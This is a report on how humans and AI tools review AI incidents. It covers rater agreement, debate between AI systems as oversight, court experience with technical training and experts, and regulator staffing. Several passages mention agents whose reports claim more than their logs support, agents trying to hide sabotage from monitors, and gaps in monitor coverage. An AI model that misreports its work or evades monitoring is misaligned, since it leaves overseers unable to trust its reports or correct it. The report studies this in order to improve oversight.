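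*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) shows why the correction for chance matters. Two people labelled 300 records of AI incidents by how organisations had responded. One applied the label "conflict of interest protections" to three records and the other to eight, with only one record in common. They still agreed on 97% of the records, because both left the label off nearly all of them. Chance alone would have produced 96.4% agreement, so kappa was only 0.17. For "incident investigation", a more common label, kappa was 0.88.

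Engineers can agree closely about causes when they have a few broad categories and shared rules. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of an AI service into four root causes, such as infrastructure or configuration. A second round of labelling on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement (a kappa of 1.00) between its author and one engineer at Meta, but they compared only 20 incidents. Two people who disagree about one case in ten would still agree on all 20 about 12% of the time.

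Judging harm seems harder. Three people tagged five AI security incidents for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), and their tags overlapped by 71% on average. They disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. This is a rare hint that expertise changes how people classify AI incidents, but the sample is tiny.

None of these studies asked people to score incidents on a common severity scale. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) comes closest, by comparing experts' priorities with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth. In the incident-based ranking, prompt injection came twelfth and misinformation second. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.20 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones,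 and the uncertainty range included zero. The experts may have been thinking about future attacks, which past incidents can't show. Even so, a severity scale based on expert opinion could differ greatly from one based on past cases.

AI readers don't reliably settle such disagreements. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts judged whether agents had behaved acceptably during analytical work. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the expert majority 65% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 53% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. The AI readers were unanimous in 34 of 60 cases, and in those they matched the experts 88% of the time. A company could halve its experts' reading by sending them only the cases on which the AI readers disagreed, but about one in eight of the verdicts it accepted automatically would be wrong.

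An AI reader may also accept an agent's claims too readily. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims from agents' reports by hand and found that the logs supported 36. Their AI checker accepted 66. The resulting kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.19, so the researchers were right to draw no conclusions from the checker's verdicts. An AI reader that does well on one question may do badly on another. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), AI scanners broadly agreed with human graders, but one that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for tool failures could not tell good transcripts from bad ones. A company should test its AI reader separately on each question it wants answered.

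### Two AI systems arguing before a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a less informed judge chooses between them. The method depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood when a capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read and quote from the stories, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. They were right 78% of the time with a single AI adviser that was assigned to argue for the wrong answer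 in half the cases. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the exchange.

In further tests, an AI judge became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, because the adviser's skill helped it more when it was arguing for the wrong answer. With two debaters, the judge's accuracy rose as they became more persuasive. A board that hears only the company's account of an incident is more like the judge with one adviser. It is probably better off than that judge if the company is usually right, but a more polished presentation won't help it recognise when the company is wrong.

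Later results are weaker. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and did not improve with a single adviser. The gain is less impressive than it looks because these judges started below 50%, so even random guessing afterwards would have improved their accuracy.

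In the first study of *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from an AI. Some also read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading these arguments made them more accurate when the AI's own answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. Across both groups, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer.

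| Human judges in | Without AI help | With one AI adviser | With AI arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, adviser group | 51% | 49% | – |
| Carro and colleagues, debate group | 41% | – | 58% |
| *Confirmation bias* | 55% | 69% | 73% |

Verified quotations may explain much of the difference. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true. In earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate mostly helped when debaters had information that the judge lacked, which fits this explanation. Incident review could also use verified quotations, because debaters can quote logs and transcripts, and software can check that the quotations are exact. But an exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out what came before.

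Khan and colleagues also trained their judges, kept the best 21 of 30, and used models inclined to be honest. An agent trying to hide sabotage might argue differently. Debate may also help less as the gap in capability between AI systems and their judges grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four simulated contests in which every method of oversight worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

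Carro and colleagues raised accuracy to 65% with little extra effort by combining several judges' separate answers in a vote weighted by confidence. Discussion did not improve accuracy, since judges in the human groups were right 63% of the time before they talked and 62% afterwards. A review committee could collect written verdicts before its members meet, and ask anyone who changes their mind during the meeting to explain why.

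### Evidence without a verdict

AI help seems safer when it gives people material to check and lets them draw the conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by AI. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human checkers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

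The researchers then gave the human checkers different kinds of AI help with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely too much on the AI. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right, did no harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. As the checkers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse at checking.

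*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives another example of people following bad suggestions. Participants saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

A useful assistant for an incident reviewer might find the log entries before and after a disputed action without stating whether the agent broke a rule. The company would need to keep measuring whether the assistant helped, since a tool that suits a new risk officer might hinder an experienced one.

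### An experiment to compare compliance staff, engineers and mixed teams

A decisive experiment would give the same incident files to all three groups and score their decisions against known answers. The organisers would run agents in a sealed environment and plant the events themselves. Some files would contain an obvious break-in, others a subtle one, and others harmless activity that looked alarming. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) uses a similar method for programming. Its participants worked with an agent on six tasks while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Some tasks had blatant defects, some had silent ones and some had none.

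Each file would contain the alert, a one-page summary, the full transcript and the system logs. Reviewers would decide whether an incident had occurred, whether the monitor had covered it, whether to pause the agent and whether a proposed repair removed the cause. The organisers should not ask reviewers to judge the agent's intent, because planting an event doesn't tell the organisers why the agent responded as it did. They should also score each decision separately. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who step in while a system is running from those who fix recurring faults and those who enforce rules. A compliance officer could be very good at enforcing rules but poor at stepping in while a system is running.

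Participants would work in pairs, because two people might do better than one whatever their professions. A third of the pairs would be compliance staff, a third engineers and a third mixed. Each person would record an answer before talking to the other, to show how well people did alone and whether the discussion helped. The organisers would also ask each person how thorough they had been and record which logs they opened. *Looks Fine to Me* separates these measures from whether participants dealt with the defect, which is sensible because people can be confident even when they have missed an error.

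Half of each person's files would contain only the alert and summary, and the other half would also include the full record. If compliance staff did as well as engineers on the first half but worse than engineers on the second, they would probably lack the skill to use the extra evidence. If the full record helped both groups equally, the summaries would be the bigger problem, and companies should fix those before paying for courses.

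The experiment would be large but feasible. If one kind of pair got 60% of decisions right and another got 75%, the experiment would need about 150 independent decisions from each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Decisions by the same pair are not independent. If each pair reviewed 12 files and its results had a correlation of 0.1, the number needed would be multiplied by 1 + (11 × 0.1), or 2.1, and rise to about 315. With three kinds of pair, that means 27 pairs of each kind, or 162 people in all. At half an hour a file, the reviews would take about 970 person-hours, a little less than the human judges' work in Khan's study. Testing whether the full record helps one profession more than another would take more people.

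Real incidents would have to be common in these files to keep the experiment affordable, and this would make them easier to spot than in ordinary work. A company could check for this effect by later slipping a few of the same files into its normal alert queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

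## Court records before and after judges got training or specialist help

Court records can show how people decide when a company may lose millions or a defendant may go to prison, which experiments rarely do. Judges also usually have to give reasons, which a higher court may reject. The United States has decades of rulings by judges who took a course in a technical subject partway through their careers. Nothing comparable exists for people who review AI incidents.

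The weakness of these records is that judges choose whether to take a course. Suppose parties appeal 20% of rulings by judges who are curious about economics and 30% of rulings by other judges. If only the curious judges attend, and the course teaches them nothing, the trained judges' appeal rate will still be ten percentage points lower.

### Economics training and antitrust appeals

Antitrust law restricts mergers and business practices that harm competition, so judges often have to choose between economists hired by opposing sides. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, cite a survey in which only 24% of 42 antitrust economists thought judges usually understood the economics. They recorded whether anyone appealed each of 714 American antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006, reasoning that parties who employ their own economists can recognise an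 economic mistake and will pay for an appeal only if they think a higher court might agree. They then compared judges who had already taken a basic course at the Law and Economics Center, now part of George Mason University, with those who had not.

Parties appealed 22.7% of the 97 decisions by trained judges and 35.5% of the 617 by untrained judges. Much of this gap comes from 73 decisions by in-house judges at the Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, rather than from training. None of these judges had taken the course, and parties appealed 92% of their decisions to the commission itself. Without those decisions, the appeal rate for untrained judges falls to about 28%.

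Baye and Wright dealt with this by adjusting for the type of case, the plaintiff, the court's region and the year. They also separated complex cases from simple ones, counting a case as complex if the decision contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "expert report". After these adjustments, parties appealed trained judges' decisions about 10 percentage points less often in simple cases, but training made no detectable difference in complex ones. Adjusting further for the judge's political party, antitrust experience and postgraduate education hardly changed the results.

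Even the result for simple cases is weak. In the versions with the most adjustments, it was statistically significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. The definition of complexity may also have contributed to it. If the course made judges more likely to write about economics, some of their decisions would have counted as complex when an untrained judge's decision in the same case would have counted as simple. The trained judges' remaining "simple" cases would then have been unusually easy, and parties would have appealed fewer of them even if the course had taught the judges nothing useful. Wright also worked at George Mason, the university that hosts the centre.

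### The same courses, rulings and prison sentences

The centre ran its main course for federal judges from 1976 to 1998, and by 1990 about 40% of them had attended. Judges spent roughly two weeks at a beachside hotel, with their expenses paid and their families welcome. Their teachers were economists, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Businesses and conservative foundations provided much of the money.

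*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) better handles the problem that judges chose whether to attend. It leaves out judges who never took the course and compares those who took it at different times. If one judge attended in 1980 and a colleague on the same court attended in 1984, the colleague's rulings between those years show roughly how the first judge's might have changed without the course. For much of the period, the course had more applicants than places and admitted them in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so the judges who had attended were unlikely to be getting different kinds of cases.

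Ash and colleagues applied this method to about 200,000 appeal court cases and a million criminal sentences. After the course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions, though the effect faded over time. They also voted against federal labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and their sentences were roughly 20% longer.

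There are two reasons for caution about the finding on agencies. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already shifting before they attended, so some may have signed up because their views were changing. The effect also disappears when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year on the court. The sentencing result is steadier in this respect, although Ash and colleagues could not rule out an earlier trend there either. Because every judge in the comparison eventually attended, the method reveals little about long-term effects or how judges who never applied would have responded.

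### Competence, a viewpoint, or both

The course probably taught judges some economics. Fewer appeals in simple cases are what one would expect if judges had become better at basic economics, and the judges started using economic concepts in their opinions. But Ash and colleagues found no increase in statistical language, and possibly a decrease. Other judges also didn't cite the trained judges' opinions more often afterwards, which they might have done if the opinions had become more useful.

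The evidence that judges also absorbed a viewpoint is stronger, especially in the sentencing results. Economists of that school argued that harsher punishment can deter crime when offenders are unlikely to be caught, and many of them wanted to legalise drugs. Trained judges became clearly more likely to imprison people for non-drug crimes, but for drug crimes the increase was about half as large and not statistically significant. Judges seem to have applied this thinking to sentencing even though their teachers barely discussed criminal law.

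Ash and colleagues say the material was all within mainstream economics, and suggest that its academic respectability made it more persuasive. A course for people who review AI incidents could also skew their decisions without teaching anything false. An AI company could truthfully teach state officials that fewer than 2% of a monitor's alerts are real and that pausing a test is expensive. If the company said little about activity the monitor doesn't detect, the officials would understand alerts better but might dismiss too many of them.

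The companies whose incidents these officials judge should therefore not pay for the course or control what it covers. Henry Manne, who founded the programme, recalled that he wrote to eleven large corporations for money, basing his appeal heavily on antitrust, and that ten of them each gave $10,000 within weeks. Inviting a few critics to lecture would not be enough to balance such a course. Manne invited liberal economists too, but George Priest, who taught there regularly, said they were given topics, such as supply and demand, on which their politics made little difference.

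Public money removes one source of bias but does not guarantee balance. For example, some lawyers thought an official video for patent jurors favoured the patent office. It would help if engineers from AI companies and people who investigate those companies wrote the syllabus together. The organisers should also test officials on both sound and flawed incident reports before and after the course, to see whether it improved their judgement or only changed their attitude.

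### What appeals and reversals measure

Neither an appeal nor a reversal proves that the judge made a mistake. An appeal shows that someone thinks the ruling is wrong, or at least worth fighting, and can afford to do so, while a reversal shows that a higher court disagrees with it. Parties also appeal more often when more money is at stake, and they may settle before the higher court rules. American appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, so a judge who misreads a technical record may never be reversed for it.

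The economics courses could also have reduced appeals by leading judges to think alike, whether or not their rulings became more accurate. By the late 1990s, about half of the cases in the federal appeal courts had at least one graduate of the main course on the panel. A party who lost before a trained trial judge may have expected an appeal judge with the same training to agree with the ruling.

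The reversal figure for trained judges also comes from very few cases. Higher courts reversed 13.6% of the trained judges' decisions they reviewed, compared with 23.7% for untrained judges. But parties appealed only 22 of the trained judges' decisions, so 13.6% means three reversals, and two more would have almost closed the gap. Baye and Wright therefore rely mainly on appeals rather than reversals.

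People who review AI incidents don't have even this imperfect check, because when an alert is wrongly closed, there is usually no losing party who knows enough to object. Even if they had it, seeded cases would be a better measure than an appeal rate.

### Judges with technical training

If a two-week course doesn't help with complex cases, a court can instead appoint judges with technical training. Germany's Federal Patent Court does this, and so does the Unified Patent Court, which has heard patent disputes for much of the European Union since 2023. In the Unified Patent Court's central division, two legally trained judges normally sit with one technical judge from a pool. Traumann and Blumenröder (2025), in *The Unified Patent Court 2025*, count around 75 technical judges, mostly in physics and mechanical engineering. The court had 129 legal and technical judges in total at the end of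 2025, according to Klos (2026), in *All UPC judges and their current capacities*.

A technical judge has a vote and joins the private discussion where the panel decides the case. A legally trained judge who has misunderstood an expert can therefore learn of the mistake before the ruling, whereas an appeal comes only afterward. WTS Patent's *Technical judges* (2026) says that courts with technical judges make more consistent decisions and understand technology better than courts that rely on outside experts. That may be right, but it is an assessment, not a measured result, and it accompanies a proposal by Poland's patent attorneys to seat patent specialists as lay judges.

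According to Baye and Wright, a 2001 study by Kimberly Moore found no difference in reversal rates between American patent appeal judges with technical backgrounds and those without. Technical knowledge could still help when it matches the case, but a chemist may have little advantage in a dispute about software. A pool of technical judges helps with this mismatch if it covers the right fields. The Unified Patent Court added technical judges in 2023 and 2024 to keep up with cases in areas such as electricity, according to JUVE Patent's *UPC technical judges*. An AI regulator that appointed only security engineers to its review panel would still lack someone who could judge a model's written reasoning.

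The main objection to technical judges is that nobody can cross-examine them. If a technical judge holds an outdated view and explains it only in the judges' private discussion, the parties cannot correct it, and the other judges may defer to the one colleague who seems to know the subject. Outside work can also create conflicts of interest. JUVE Patent reports that the Unified Patent Court has so far employed all its technical judges case by case, so many of them presumably need other jobs. This problem would be worse for an AI regulator, since many qualified people work for the companies it regulates or hope to.

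### Technical advisers in East Asian courts

In Japan, Taiwan and China, technical advisers assist the courts, but only the legally trained judges vote. These systems differ mostly in how much of the advice the parties can hear.

Japan's specialist patent courts have full-time research officials, many of them former patent examiners, who work on nearly every technical case. There are also about 200 part-time advisers, roughly two-thirds of them academics, according to the Courts of Japan's *Use of Expert Knowledge of Technology*. In one common format, three of these part-time advisers attend a session with the judges and both parties. Each side presents the technology for about half an hour, sometimes with the products on the table. The judges and advisers then question the parties, the parties question each other, and the advisers explain technical points. A party who thinks an adviser has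 misunderstood something can object immediately. The courts expect the system to make rulings faster and more accurate, but they give no figures showing that it has.

Taiwan set up a specialist IP court in 2008 with technical examination officers modelled partly on Japan's research officials. Most are patent examiners on loan from the patent office, according to Winkler Partners' *Technical examination officers at Taiwan's IP Court*. They can question the parties and give the judge their opinion of the case. For years the court's rules kept their written reports secret, according to the patent attorneys' association APAA (2023). An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2013) warned that parties might see the officer as a "shadow judge" with crucial influence over the result.

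In *The impact of Technical Examination Officers on the Taiwan Intellectual Property Court*, Chiang (2016) concluded that the court believed in an impartial technical truth. Secrecy seems harmless if every technical question has one correct answer that a neutral expert can report. That belief fits AI incidents poorly, because equally neutral experts may disagree about an agent's intent.

Under a 2023 change to Taiwan's law, the court may disclose an officer's report, and it must let the parties respond before it bases a judgment on technical knowledge from the officer, according to TIPLO's *Intellectual Property Case Adjudication Act* (2023). The right to respond matters more, because the court can still choose not to disclose the report. But a party who responds to the officer's conclusions without seeing the full report may miss the assumption behind them.

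*Technical Investigation Officer System in CHINA*, by the Beijing judge Liu (2021), explains that China's technical investigation officers sign the judgment and that parties can ask for an officer to be removed from a case. The parties can see from the signature who advised the judge, but not what the adviser said. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court requires two officers for cases that are major, complex or cross several fields, according to China Daily.

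The Beijing court has also published the most specific claim about speed. *Technical experts help improve efficiency of IP-related cases* (Cao, 2025) reports that 306 experts had helped with 4,360 cases by the end of 2024, and that the court said this had contributed to a cut of nearly 25% in how long such cases took. The report doesn't specify what the court compared these cases with. Technical cases completed each year rose from 1,430 in 2016 to 4,524 in 2024, but a court that receives more cases and hires more judges will complete more anyway. The figures also don't show whether the rulings became more accurate.

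### Why American judges rarely appoint their own experts

American federal judges have long been able to appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) reports a survey of all active federal trial judges by the Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the courts. Among the 431 judges who replied, 87% of those with an opinion thought such experts could be useful in at least some cases. Only 20% of all respondents had ever appointed one, and about half of those had done so just once.

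The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and many gave several reasons:

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system, in which each side presents its own case | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty getting the expert paid | 14 |
| Recognising the need too late | 13 |
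| Unfamiliarity with the procedure | 11 |

Judges can't expect the parties to suggest appointing an expert, since a party was the first to suggest it in only seven of 61 cases. Most of the judges who made an unplanned appointment just before or during a trial wished they had acted sooner. A regulator with 15 days or less to assess an AI incident has far less time, so it would need to choose its experts and agree on their fees before an incident happens.

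Judges still seem to appoint experts only rarely. None of the judges in Baye and Wright's 714 antitrust decisions appointed one. Sidak, an economist whom a judge had appointed in a patent case, called the practice "rarely employed" in *Court Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013). In *Barber v. Frakes* (2022), the court repeated that such appointments should be reserved for exceptional cases.

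Judges nearly always agree with the experts they appoint. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue had been resolved in line with the expert's advice. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said it had and two said it had not. In the other five cases, the expert had given no advice or had supplied only part of the information behind the outcome. One judge who disliked the procedure told them that appointing an expert amounts to deciding the case.

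The result matched the court-appointed expert's advice in 51 of 58 cases, but this doesn't prove that judges deferred to the expert. Judges tended to appoint an expert when the parties' own experts had reached a stalemate or when one side had no expert, so any credible new evidence was likely to settle the matter. In 21 of the cases where the result matched the advice, judges volunteered that the advice had not been the only or most important factor. Experiments with mock jurors have also found no special deference to court-appointed experts. Still, the high rate of agreement could mean either that the experts were nearly always right or that judges couldn't tell when they were wrong.

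One of Cecil and Willging's cases suggests how to reduce this dependence. Opponents of a new school for children with disabilities said the site lay on an earthquake fault. Distinguished experts on each side contradicted each other, and the defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled the question. The judge reopened the hearing rather than rule that the opponents had failed to prove their case, and he appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and construction went ahead. The expert helped the judge get evidence that neither side had supplied, so the judge did not have to decide which geologist sounded more convincing. An expert appointed to examine an AI incident could likewise ask the company to rerun the agent or hand over logs it had left out.

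Hidden influence is also a problem. More than half of the judges who answered had spoken to their expert without the parties present, though about half of those kept to practical matters such as availability. With the parties' permission, one expert sat beside the judge through a long trial and discussed the evidence with him during breaks, and neither revealed what they had said. Another judge kept a record of such conversations and told the parties exactly what was said. The second approach keeps most of the benefit of private teaching and lets the parties correct the expert's mistakes.

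### Opposing experts giving evidence together

In concurrent evidence, sometimes called "hot-tubbing", the experts for both sides testify together. They usually meet beforehand to list where they agree and disagree. In court, the judge takes them through the disagreements one by one, and each expert can answer or question the other directly. In an ordinary trial, days may pass between one expert's claim and the other's reply, and a lawyer with no technical training asks most of the questions.

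Baye and Wright mention the procedure among proposed reforms to antitrust trials, but their data cannot be used to test it. The case for it is based mainly on the experience of judges and lawyers who have used it, and their satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. Comparing rulings with and without it would have the same problem as comparing trained and untrained judges, because judges choose the cases in which to use it. In mock-trial research, an opposing expert often made jurors doubt sound research as well as flawed research, which is a reason for caution.

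The usual worry is that the more forceful expert will win. Goldman's warning about polished speakers applies even more when two experts argue face to face, and the slower thinker may be right. Written statements made before the session would help the judge see whether an expert who gave way did so because of a better argument or only a more forceful one.

The procedure would suit the invented overnight case, in which a security engineer and an alignment researcher disagree about why an agent used an old password. A risk officer could bring them together with the transcript and ask each to point to the lines that the other's explanation doesn't fit. The procedure would work less well for an outside regulator if the company employed both experts. They might disagree honestly about the agent's motives but share a reason to keep quiet about a gap in the logs, so the regulator would need to bring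 its own expert.

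## Surveys and staffing figures for courts, companies and regulators

Court records rarely show whether judges understood the evidence. To find out, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, questioned 400 American state judges about the Supreme Court's *Daubert* ruling. The ruling lists four things a judge can consider before admitting scientific evidence: whether the claim is testable, how often the method gives wrong results, whether other scientists have reviewed the work, and whether the field generally accepts it.

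A claim can be tested only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong. *Justice Is Blind to Scientific Evidence* (Kosko, 2002) gives the example of the Big Bang theory, which predicts more hydrogen than helium in the universe, so finding the reverse would falsify it. An engineer's claim that an agent broke a rule by accident is falsifiable only if the engineer can say what the transcript or a rerun would look like if the claim were wrong.

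Only 5% of the judges (about 20) showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% (about 16) of error rates.

Gatowski and colleagues chose a random, representative sample of state court judges, and 71% of those they approached gave a telephone interview. Even if every judge who didn't take part had understood error rates, fewer than a third of those approached would have understood them. The scoring is a better reason for caution than the sample, because a judge who can't explain an error rate clearly may still be alarmed by a bad one. But the questions were not impossible, since most judges understood peer review and general acceptance, according to Kosko.

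Moreno reports in *Eyes Wide Shut* that the judges nevertheless overwhelmingly supported the role the ruling gave them, even in states that used a different test, and that 94% said the ruling had at least some value for their decisions. A judge can find a checklist useful without being able to explain every item on it, so these answers don't measure confidence. Kosko quotes a more direct finding from an article in the judges' magazine *Judicature* about what appears to be the same survey: "many judges did not recognize their lack of understanding." Judges who don't know they have misunderstood something are unlikely to ask for help with it.

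The judges gave more weight to general acceptance than to the other factors. This may be a sensible way to cope, and it is close to what Cheng recommends. But this approach doesn't work for a new monitor that only one company uses, because outside experts have not had a chance to accept or reject it.

Judges can also become stricter without understanding more. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) found that federal judges were more likely to examine expert evidence before trial, and to limit or exclude it, in 1998 than in 1991, before *Daubert*. Moreno quotes another study of federal courts, which found more active screening but could not determine whether it led to better outcomes. Gatowski surveyed state judges, so these findings don't show that the same judges were excluding evidence they didn't understand.

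### Later surveys of judges

The closest later survey asked judges about training and forensic science instead of asking them to explain the *Daubert* factors, so it is not a replication. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2025) summarises the results, which Brandon Garrett and colleagues first published in 2021. They surveyed 164 judges from 39 states who had attended programmes at the National Judicial College, so the results may give too favourable a picture of judges in general.

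On average, these judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but they still did much better than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners. The people who produce evidence therefore don't always know best how often it is wrong. An engineer who built a monitor may likewise be too optimistic about it.

Only 29.6% of the judges reported more than a week of training in forensic evidence. Those with more training reported excluding more forensic evidence. CSAFE says the effectiveness of extra training is unknown, and these judges may simply have become more sceptical. The judges most wanted more training in the fields they already considered reliable, such as DNA, toxicology and digital evidence. This makes sense if they encounter these fields most often, but people who choose their own training may neglect the evidence most likely to mislead them.

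Wise and Safer gave 160 American judges 14 questions about eyewitness testimony, and the judges answered 55% correctly on average, according to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*. Many didn't know that a witness's confidence at trial is only weakly related to accuracy. Years of experience as a lawyer or judge made no difference to the scores. One would expect this if judges seldom learn which witnesses were mistaken.

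The judges in that survey also rated jurors' knowledge of eyewitnesses higher than experts did, and were reluctant to let experts explain the subject in court. Likewise, an executive who assumes the board already understands false alarms will see no reason to spend ten minutes of a meeting explaining them.

### Answering a questionnaire and reading a case file

None of these surveys asked judges to find a fault in an actual file. A judge who has never heard the word "falsifiability" may still ask an expert what would have changed their mind, while another might define the word perfectly but not notice that an expert's conclusion would have been the same whatever the test had shown. Kovera and McAuliff's experiment measured judges' ability to notice flaws more directly, and the judges with scientific training spotted one of its three flaws but not the others.

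*Current state*, a 2026 review of research on DNA evidence, describes work by de Roo and colleagues that comes closer to ordinary practice. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges struggled to recognise flawed forensic reports, and they examined reports from well-known and reputable institutions less closely. A questionnaire about error rates would not reveal this habit, because the habit concerns when people bother to use what they know.

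The habit could matter a great deal for AI incidents. Most reports about advanced agents come from a few famous companies, and officials have reason to trust them because their research is technically strong. But a company that builds excellent models can still leave an inconvenient fact out of a one-page summary. An official who wanted to check for this bias could give colleagues a set of old reports, some with the company's name removed, and compare how many questions they ask about the named and unnamed ones.

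### Testing knowledge in companies

Surveys of directors, internal auditors and compliance staff often ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI, or their board's. Given the surveys of judges, these answers deserve little weight. The wording is also vague. "Does your board have enough AI expertise?" could refer to anything from knowing the vocabulary to being able to build a monitor, so a director who knows only a few basic terms could honestly answer yes.

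Self-ratings can fall as people learn more. A compliance officer who has never heard of base rates may feel comfortable with a monitor with a 0.5% false-alarm rate. After a good course, the officer knows that most of the monitor's alerts could still be false and may feel less confident. If the company judged the course by comparing self-ratings before and after, it would conclude that the course had failed.

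A question that tests knowledge takes little longer to answer. A survey could ask, "A monitor catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions. One session in 10,000 contains an incident. Are fewer than 5% of its alerts real, about half, or more than 90%?" The right answer is fewer than 5%. Asking respondents how sure they are, from a guess to certain, would then measure the gap between confidence and knowledge that the surveys of judges only suggest. The survey could then give a short incident summary that omits whether the monitor was connected to the run, and count how many people ask.

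Survey results depend as much on who answers as on the questions. Staff who volunteer for a survey about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Combining risk officers with the engineers who advise them could also produce a respectable average score even if the person who signs the decision knows very little.

Describing a whole profession requires a large sample. With 400 people, a result of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If a company tests its 12 reviewers and three get a question right, the plausible range for reviewers of that kind is roughly 5% to 57%. That range is too wide to be useful as an industry statistic, but the company can still use the test to identify the nine reviewers who should learn the material before the next incident.

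Faigman reports that fewer than 5,000 applicants to American law schools in 2023, or 6.6%, had majored in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, while more than 50,000 came from the arts, humanities and social sciences. A psychology graduate may know plenty about error rates, and some lawyers learn technical material at work, so a degree is a poor substitute for a test of technical knowledge. But a company that picks a lawyer at random to judge a monitor will probably get someone without a technical degree.

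### California's posts and money

Budget papers give a rough idea of how much reviewing public authorities are likely to do under a law. California's are useful because they list posts and funding for individual laws. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) sets out the governor's proposals for the financial year 2026–27, including those for SB 53.

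| Purpose | Agency | Proposed posts | Proposed money, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for AI incident reports and risk summaries (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $618,000 |
| Implementing SB 53 | Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million |
| A guide to cooperation on AI and cybersecurity | Office of Emergency Services | 2 | $717,000 |
| Helping cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations | Office of Emergency Services | 3 | $668,000 |

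The office would have 1,914 posts, two of them for AI incident reports. It would get slightly more money for work on pets than for these reports. The comparison is a little unfair, because the pet work involves helping every city and county with its emergency plans, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI. Still, two people is a very small team for a subject that requires knowledge of both security and model behaviour. In March 2026, the committee's staff recommended leaving the requests open, so these figures are what the governor requested, not current staffing.

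The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) had earlier given a higher estimate, putting the office's costs possibly in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on staffing, plus the cost of setting up the reporting system. That estimate covered reviewing incident reports, receiving risk summaries, writing annual reports and perhaps making regulations. The budget request mentions only the channels for receiving reports and summaries. Other staff may do the reviewing, but a state could easily end up with a good system for receiving reports and too few people to question them.

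The office can also draw on other people. The reporting portal is on the web page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, whose staff should be well placed to judge how an agent got into a server, though they may be less able to judge a chain of thought. The office has also recruited at least one specialist in AI policy. According to the list of contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Michael Chen, who worked on it at Oxford, has since joined the office, while another writer has gone to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves illustrate the competition for a small number of people, though one list can't measure the job market.

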